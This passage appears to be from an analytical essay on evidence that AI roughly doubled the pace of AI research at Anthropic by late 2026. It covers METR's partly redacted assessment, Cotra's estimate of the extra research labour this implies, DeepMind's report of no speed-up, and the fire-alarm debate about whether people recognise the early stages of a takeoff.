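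People outside Anthropic had much less evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the released models could still argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that the trend had otherwise not changed. The scores of later, unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely. METR dated these models from the day most employees could use them, so some were already in use inside Anthropic before any outsider knew they existed.

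METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part at first. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

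nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, proposed a different cause. OpenAI's models had also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems step by step. Nobody attributed that change to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was simply getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

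This would help explain why METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included every developer. METR itself suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. In 2027, a delayed benefit from a training method should give Anthropic a new, steady pace, while a growing contribution from AI should keep the pace rising, unless further progress becomes harder at the same rate. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell a steady fast pace from a rising one.

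METR may have had better evidence on this point, but readers cannot check whether it did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

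Publishing the hidden evidence might not have ended the argument, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The published result lost some of its qualifications as it spread. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. Such tasks are the easiest for people to grade, and progress on open-ended work may have been slower.

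### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling the productivity of researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She works backwards from METR's estimate in three steps.

First, Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of its software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to provide all the extra progress. If software used to account for half of the growth, it must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If it used to account for two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

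In the second step, she assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In the simplest model of this kind, progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more labour to keep up its new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, Anthropic would need about ten times the labour it would have without AI, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

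Her conclusion is sensitive to METR's estimate because the second step squares it. The table applies the first two steps to other possible results, assuming software originally provided between half and two thirds of the growth.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of software progress | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
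| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by any of these rates, so the labour required could be anywhere from about twice to 25 times the old amount, even if we accept the square root. Labour has a much smaller effect under Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions, and doubling progress would require between 21 and 39 times as much of it. But they were considering extra researchers, who get in each other's way. Cotra has in mind the same researchers working faster, as if each had ten days for every day that passed outside, so a smaller effect of labour would be less appropriate here.

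Cotra finds some support in informal polls of Anthropic employees, who reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR considered this very loose evidence because people voted by adding emoji to messages. Cotra's estimate is of similar size and does not depend on the polls, but both figures are uncertain, and their agreement is not a measurement.

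The calculation also assumes that the extra progress came from more labour. If AI helped researchers choose better experiments, it would save computing power as well, and the company could double its progress with a smaller increase in labour. A smaller increase would also be enough if some of the acceleration came from a training method that arrived late, as nostalgebraist suggests.

If Cotra is roughly right, outsiders were already in a mild version of the position Hutter described. While a government took a month to consider a report from Anthropic, the company's researchers could do ten months' worth of thinking. But experiments and training runs would not go ten times as fast, which is why the models improved only about twice as fast.

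### Evidence that little had changed

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

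According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains.

Both statements could be true, although they sound contradictory. If software research has become twice as hard and AI has made it twice as productive, progress will continue at its old rate and the capability index will show no acceleration. Without AI, the rate of progress would have halved, so the chief would be right to call AI a major factor. A steady trend therefore does not show that AI is contributing little.

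DeepMind's report counts against the idea that good coding agents automatically double a laboratory's rate of progress, since DeepMind had such agents and saw no comparable change. It does not refute METR's report, because the two concern different companies. Anthropic may have used AI more effectively in its research or started from a lower rate of progress.

In September, the writer and futurist Ramez Naam made a more general case against an explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but said the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to become self-sustaining. He argued that progress gets harder as a field advances, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies might need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He saw no signs of runaway acceleration, but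 said that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needed better data.

METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, weakens Naam's claim that there was no acceleration more than his claim about the loop. A company can double its speed while recursive criticality, the measure of whether each improvement leads to a larger one, stays below 1, in which case the boost from AI would eventually fade. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, so Naam could not have used it to revise his estimate.

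### Yudkowsky and Grace on fire alarms

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky predicted that no event would make people agree that advanced AI was near. He drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which people filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that people hesitate to look alarmed when nobody else does, and that a fire alarm helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected many signs before advanced AI arrived, but thought people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

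Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disagreed with Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that real fire alarms work mainly in the way he described, and thought they were a poor model for how a society comes to take a risk seriously. Many weaker signals can make it easier for people to voice a concern, and people can respond gradually without waiting for a signal that convinces everybody.

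Anthropic's threshold was meant to be something like an alarm, since the company had chosen the sign in advance and let outsiders look for it. The result changed some minds quickly. Cotra thought it was the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. All the forecasters now expected that AI in 2027 would be more useful to a company than its entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

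Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cited METR in explaining why he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, described others who had changed their minds and included a section on the many who remained sceptical. He was surprised that so many people, including METR's team, had not expected a substantial acceleration.

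Yudkowsky was right that there would be no general agreement. Even the most carefully prepared signal so far could be explained by a fluke, a late training method or a badly chosen baseline. But informed people still changed their forecasts by years in response to it, which fits Grace's account better. These people were already following AI closely, so their reactions are weak evidence about how governments or the wider public would respond.

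The smoke experiment tested whether people would report a danger. Anthropic reported one in a limited way and let outsiders examine it, but Axios noted in August that the company was not slowing development broadly. Brinsa reports that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. People at a company can recognise an acceleration and keep contributing to it, particularly if they think their competitors will not stop.

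### What would have settled the disagreements

Some delay in recognising the acceleration was unavoidable. If a model gains 14 points a year and the pace rises to 1.9 times, the extra gain after three months is only about three points, no larger than the difference between two scores Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra. By July 2026, the extra gain would have been about nine points, which is much harder to dismiss as noise. The public still had to wait four months for METR's estimate.

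That later delay was largely due to a lack of access. Naam and other outsiders could not see unreleased models' scores, and readers of Anthropic's August report could not see that the company's private estimate was so close to 2. But access alone would not have produced agreement. METR's team was not unanimous after eleven weeks with the records, and neither were the Anthropic employees who had been there all along.

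Their remaining disagreements were mostly about measurement. Better survey questions would have given a clearer answer in February, and more precise scores would have narrowed METR's 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could have estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI by randomly varying its research teams' access to AI, much as Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying staff and computing power. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

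A few disagreements were conceptual, but they concerned acceleration, not intelligence. In February, Anthropic looked for AI replacing researchers, while METR wanted it to consider faster progress under human direction. The threshold's definition was also open to dispute. If overall progress doubled but AI alone would have made it only 1.7 times as fast, Anthropic could say that AI had not really caused the doubling. Cotra could reply that under the policy the doubling need only be plausibly attributable to AI. Anthropic could also object that the policy compares progress with the fastest earlier rate, whereas METR's baseline may have included a slow period, and more data would not settle which comparison to make.

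Nobody in these disputes denied the acceleration on the grounds that Claude was not truly intelligent. People with different views about machine minds could discuss whether 1.9 was the right number. This counts against the fear that a narrow concept of intelligence would stop people from noticing the early stages of a takeoff, at least when the AI does work they already recognise as research.

It is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody had thought to measure. METR, Anthropic and their critics all relied on tasks that people had chosen and knew how to grade. If the models had also become much better at something outside those tasks, everyone would have missed it, and there would have been no disagreement to classify.
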